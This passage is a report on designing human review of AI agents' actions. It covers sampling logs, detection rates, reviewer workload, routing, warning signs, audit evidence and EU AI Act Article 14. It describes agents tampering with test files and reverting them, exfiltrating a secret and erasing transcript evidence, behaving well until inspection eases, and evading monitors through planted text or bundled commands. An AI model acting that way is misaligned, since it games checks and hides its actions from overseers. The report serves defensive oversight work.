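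Deliberate hiding affects random sampling less, because every logged action has a known chance of selection regardless of anyone's intent. The estimate for a past lot stays valid even if an offender knows the sampling rate, the formulas and the risk scores. An offender who learns how to get a low risk score can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

This guarantee covers only what is in the log. In three of Ghosh's runs, the agent changed a test file, ran the tests and changed the file back. A separate record of every command showed the change, though the finished files did not. In a scripted demonstration, an agent sent out a secret and then erased the evidence from a transcript it could edit, but a signed record it could not access still contained everything. The real model never tried to alter its transcript in 40 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of almost 9%. A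 company should therefore keep its log where agents cannot write to it, and draw the sample from that log.

The detection probability, d, also has to be valid for hidden harm, because the upper limit from a clean sample rises as d falls. For 3,600 actions, the limit is 0.083% with perfect reviewers but 1.7% if d is 5%. If reviewers never recognise this kind of harm, a clean sample sets no upper limit.

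Seeded test actions based on ordinary accidents would overstate d when harm is hidden on purpose. The company can ask people outside the review team to write tests with deliberately hidden harm, and measure d on those. This estimate covers only the kinds of concealment the test writers thought of, so it is probably still too high for a capable attacker.

Guarantees about future actions fail completely, because they assume that the harmful-action rate is stable or changes for reasons unrelated to the inspections. An offender can behave well until the company moves to reduced inspection and then do harm, much like the worst case for Dodge's plan. A long clean record is therefore a reason to inspect less only if the company is worried about accidents. When d is 50%, the sample has a 0.18% chance of catching a single deliberate theft, and would catch it only after the data had been taken.

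## A complete review plan worked through with numbers

The invented company's five reviewers complete 960 reviews a day, 600 of held actions and 360 of randomly sampled ones. How much harm they prevent depends mainly on how many of the day's 100 harmful actions are among the 600 held. Suppose 70 are. The other 30 are among the 99,400 actions that run without approval, so 0.03% of those actions are harmful.

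### One day under the plan

| Part of the plan | Setting |
|---|---|
| Critical harm, such as leaking source code | Withhold the access it needs, or hold every action that could cause it |
| Held actions | 600 a day, reviewed before sampled ones; the software refuses any that wait more than ten minutes |
| Random sample | 360 a day, drawn after the actions have run, from a log that agents cannot edit |
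| Seeded test actions | Ten a day, mixed with the real ones |
| Harmful findings in the sample | A second reviewer checks each one |
| Rejected lot | Pause the agents that share the likely cause |

The result depends heavily on the detection probability d. The lowest d in the next table is the one for Anthropic's paid testers. The last two rows show how long it takes to complete a sample that leaves a 5% risk of accepting a stream in which 0.1% of actions are harmful.

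| | d = 80% | d = 50% | d = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful held actions that reviewers stop | 56 | 35 | about 10 |
| Harmful held actions that they approve | 14 | 35 | about 60 |
| Harmful actions that run without approval | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total harmful actions that run | 44 | 65 | about 90 |
| Working days per decision, c = 0 | 10 | 17 | 61 |
| Working days per decision, c = 2 | 22 | 35 | 129 |

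Random selection is useful for measuring harm but prevents very little of it. If the company instead used all 960 reviews to approve or refuse randomly chosen actions, reviewers would see about one harmful action a day. At a d of 80%, they would stop 0.8 harmful actions a day, compared with 56 under the original plan.

The figure of 70 assumes that risk scores identify harmful actions very well. Under the earlier rule, which held actions with the highest expected cost of harm, only about six of the 600 held actions would be harmful. Reviewers would stop five of them, and 95 harmful actions would run. That rule could still be the better choice, because one $5 million leak costs as much as 100,000 overwritten files. The company should therefore report the cost of the harm it stops as well as the number of harmful actions.

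The 960 reviews take 32 of the team's 40 hours a day, and test actions take another 20 minutes. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the sampled actions, second checks at 15 minutes each take about an hour, and utilisation is 83%. If they wrongly flag 5%, second checks take four and a half hours and utilisation reaches 92%, where waits rise steeply. The company needs other staff to repair the 44 harmful actions a day, because at an hour each, repairs would take more than the team's 40 hours.

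### What the company can claim

When d is 80%, the plan with c = 0 requires 3,744 sampled actions. If second reviewers confirm no harm in any of them, the company can say, for example, "If more than 0.1% of the actions that ran without approval had been harmful, our checks would have found at least one such action 95% of the time." This statement covers about a million actions over about ten days, so it allows for up to about 1,000 harmful actions, while the true number is about 300.

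The sample doesn't cover held actions that reviewers wrongly approved, so the company has to estimate those separately. If reviewers rightly refuse 56 actions a day and catch 80% of the harmful ones they see, about 70 held actions a day are harmful and 14 of them run. Because d was measured on 385 test actions, the number that run could plausibly be from 10 to 19. Adding 19 to the 99 a day that a clean sample cannot rule out gives 118 in 100,000. A cautious upper estimate of the undetected harmful-action rate is therefore 0.12%, compared with a true rate of 0.044%.

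This calculation uses the same d for held and sampled actions. Harm in the sample may be harder to recognise, because the risk scores did not flag it. If d were only 40% for sampled actions, the 99 would rise to 199.

A clean sample is also fairly unlikely. The stream's true rate of 0.03% lies between the acceptable rate of 0.01% and the limit rate of 0.1%, and both plans would often reject it.

| | n = 3,744, c = 0 | n = 7,870, c = 2 |
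|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a stream at 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of rejecting the stream at 0.03% | 60% | 30% |
| Rejections in a 250-day year | 14 | 3 |
| Yearly cost at $150,000 per halt | $2.1 million | $0.5 million |

Most of these halts would be wasteful. If the 300 harmful actions in ten days are nearly all minor, at $50 each, they cost about $15,000, a tenth of the cost of a halt.

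The company can avoid this by applying a separate limit to each severity class. For minor harm, with an acceptable rate of 0.1% and a limit rate of 0.5%, it can allow four harmful actions in a sample of about 2,290. Each sample takes six or seven days, and the plan almost never rejects a stream with a harm rate of 0.03%. For serious harm, the company can keep the stricter rates and the plan with c = 2. If three of the 30 harmful actions a day are serious, that plan rejects the stream about once in 1,000 decisions, whereas the plan with c = 0 would reject it 9% of the time. However, each decision on serious harm takes 22 days with c = 2. Wald's sequential test would cut this to about 15 days on average for agents at the acceptable rate.

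### Ten times as many actions

Suppose the agents' work grows to a million actions a day, with the same share of harm and the same five reviewers. The risk scores now flag 6,000 actions a day for approval, of which 700 are harmful. Reviewers still have time for only 600, and we assume in the table that software chooses those at random and lets the other 5,400 run.

| | 100,000 actions a day | 1,000,000 actions a day |
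|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions that reviewers stop, d = 80% | 56 | 56 |
| Harmful actions that run | 44 | 944 |
| Harmful-action rate in the stream without approval | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Sample needed with c = 0 | 3,744 | 3,744 |
| Chance that this plan rejects the stream | 60% | 94% |
| Harmful actions up to the first one caught in the sample | 345 | 3,470 |

When volume grows tenfold, the sample needed to test a limit of 0.1% stays the same, so the company can measure its agents as precisely as before. But the number of harmful actions that run grows more than twentyfold, because people now review only a tenth of the risky actions. The sample would probably reveal the problem within ten days, but about 9,400 harmful actions would have run by then.

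The company could hold all 6,000 actions and refuse any that expired. Even if reviewers stopped sampling and worked without pause, they could decide on only 1,200. The software would refuse the other 4,800, about 4,200 of which would be harmless. This limits harm but also stops much of the agents' riskier work.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table shows the effect of applying one remedy at a time to the company with a million actions a day. Some of the inputs are invented, such as the share of harm that a permission accounts for, so the remedies would rank differently at another company.

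| Remedy | Harmful actions that run per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 944 | |
| 24 more reviewers, so that people review all 6,000 | 440 | About $7,200 a day in wages |
| Better routing, so that the 600 held actions contain 200 harmful ones | 840 | Work on the risk scores |
| Perfect detection | 930 | Probably unattainable |
| Withdrawing permissions behind half of the harm and half of the risky requests | 444 | Work that needs those permissions |
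| Running all agents at half speed | 444 | Half of all the agents' work |

When the number of held actions grows tenfold, the team needs 29 reviewers instead of 50, because larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity and the sample stays the same size. The added wages cover 30 extra employees, since each is available for about 80% of paid hours. These employees stop 504 more harmful actions a day at a cost of about $14 per action, which is worthwhile even if every one of those actions is minor.

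A higher detection rate d helps little while most risky actions never reach a person, but it matters a great deal once people review all 6,000. If the 29 reviewers were no better at catching harmful actions than Anthropic's testers, they would stop 95 a day instead of 560. The company should therefore measure d before it hires anyone.

Even if routing improved until all 600 held actions were harmful, reviewers would stop only 480 of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends routing low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules, and sending actions to human review if they are irreversible, external or novel, or if confidence is low. AWS warns against letting a language model assign the risk level if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could plant text that makes a request look safe. It recommends using fixed rules as the deciding signal.

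Standing approvals can also shorten the queue. A reviewer approves a routine operation once, and software then allows it without asking again. AWS says each standing approval should be revocable and cover a specific command or resource. Some OpenAI staff used a rule that allowed any command beginning with "python", which is the kind of approval AWS says nobody should issue.

Withdrawing permissions achieves about as much as 24 reviewers and takes effect immediately. Slowing every agent by half prevents the same number of harmful actions but also halves the harmless work, so it is most useful as a temporary response while the company looks for the cause. The company can also combine remedies. After withdrawing the permissions, it would need 16 reviewers instead of 29 to cover the remaining 3,000 risky requests, and only 220 harmful actions a day would run.

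If the work grows 30% a year, the company's original team will reach full utilisation in ten months. Halving the growth rate would extend that to 19 months, doubling the team would extend it to three and a half years, and doing both would extend it to six and a half years. Naito argues that slowing growth postpones overload for longer than adding capacity does. At this growth rate, halving growth gives more time than doubling the team only if the team starts below about 45% utilisation.

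### A cap on review time

A company under pressure can get more reviews from the same people by hurrying them. To prevent this, Naito proposes a capacity cap, a fixed limit on reviewers' total review time in each period, such as 100 hours a week. Work that does not fit waits until the next period. The cap limits time actually spent, so it protects reviewers even when requests are harder than expected.

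The institution sets the cap from its own records. For each type of task, it plots error rates against daily workload and keeps the workload below the point where errors start to rise. Suppose the invented company's reviewers catch 80% of test actions in their first 150 reviews of the day and 60% after that. A cap of 150 reviews each would limit the team to 750 a day. If it still reviewed 600 held actions, it could sample only 150, and a decision with c = 0 would take 25 working days instead of ten. The company would need seven reviewers to keep both held-action reviews and sampling at their present levels.

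Naito proves that the cap limits reviewers' time but not the backlog. The backlog stays bounded only if the total excess of new work over the cap is bounded. For example, if the new work over any run of days exceeds the combined cap for those days by at most four hours, the backlog never rises more than four hours above its starting size.

Limiting the number of requests may not achieve this. Naito expects people who face a limit on submissions to put more into each one. An agent could similarly combine 20 commands into one script that takes ten times as long to check, and submit it as a single request. The company should therefore also limit the review time each agent uses. Naito's argument is theoretical, so the company would have to test the cap on its own team.

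### Signs that the plan is failing

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any visible failure. It recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time per decision, escalations, overrides and the detection of seeded errors. It leaves the thresholds to each organisation, so the expected values below come from the invented company's plan.

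| Sign | Expected value | Response if it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Age of held requests | One in 1,000 waits over five minutes | Postpone sampled reviews, then pause low-priority agents or add reviewers |
| Time per decision | Two minutes on average | Compare detection in fast and slow decisions, and lower the cap if fast ones are worse |
| Test actions caught | 80%, give or take 6 points in a month | Enlarge the sample to match the new d, and find the cause |
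| Overrides (held actions that reviewers refuse) | About 18%, if they also refuse 10% of harmless ones | Check whether detection or the agents' behaviour has changed |
| Expired requests | Almost none | Refuse them, and find the agent or the gap in staffing behind them |

These signs can mislead a manager who looks at only one of them. If reviewers start to decide in one minute instead of two, utilisation falls from 80% to 40% and the queue almost disappears, but the reviewers may have stopped reading. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had less time for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

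A fall in overrides is just as ambiguous. If reviewers also catch fewer test actions, they have probably become less careful. If they catch as many as before but the random sample contains more harm, the risk scores are probably selecting the wrong actions for review. If neither measure has worsened, the agents may have improved.

When detection falls, the company needs to know whether its reviewers lack time or skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the result with what reviewers catch under normal load. If they catch 90% with time and 60% under load, more reviewers or fewer requests would help. If they catch 60% either way, the company needs a better screen or better training. The paper also recommends leaving some of the agents' work to people, so that they keep the skills to judge it.

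Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find, including by stopping an agent, pausing a workflow or revoking access to a tool. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent that has started others can leave them running unseen after someone shuts it down, so the stop command has to reach them too.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor might be an internal auditor, a customer or a regulator. Many companies will offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart names the people responsible but does not show that they catch anything. More useful evidence would include:

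1. The written definition of harm, the date of each change to it, and how often reviewers agreed when they applied it independently.
2. The sampling plan, with proof that the company fixed n and c before it saw the results. The assessor should be able to repeat the random draw from the log and get the same actions.
3. The results of all test actions, separated by kind of harm, including the ones reviewers missed. The assessor can also bring some new ones.
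4. Queue records for the worst hour of the past month, and what the software did with requests that expired.
5. A record of each approval. AWS recommends logging who decided, when the request reached them, when they answered, what they decided and any escalation. The company should also keep what the reviewer saw on the screen.
6. Every standing approval, with its limits and the name of the person who granted it.
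7. The last time someone stopped the agents, in a drill or a real incident, and how long it took.

The assessor can then pick a few completed tasks and ask reviewers to explain what the agents did, why, and where a person could have stepped in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes this as a regular test, scored on accuracy, time taken and steps missed.

Official advice differs on where to use test actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for an Australian government department, recommends placing known errors in the real approval queue. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), also recommends deliberate errors, but only in test environments, because an error in a live system could cause real harm. One of its examples is an insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose. The danger is much smaller when the approve button only records the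 answer, as in the invented company's tests. A company that cannot guarantee this should use a separate copy of the system, although reviewers may be more alert there than usual.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness could be high-risk, whereas one that only edits a company's own code probably would not be. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

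- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Otherwise, the article does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum sample, detection probability or number of reviewers.

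As of 5 December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing it took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards meant to help companies comply are unfinished.

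The European Commission's *Article 26* will require companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies will generally have to keep a system's logs for at least six months, and they will have to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A plan that mostly samples completed actions may be hard to defend for such systems. AESIA says that human approval of each action is usually the recommended level for high-risk uses, even at high volume, and advises against relying on later review when harm to people's rights would be hard to reverse. If all 100,000 of the invented company's daily actions fell into that category, it would need 521 reviewers. It would be more realistic to identify the few actions that affect people's rights, such as rejecting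 an application, and hold all of them for approval.
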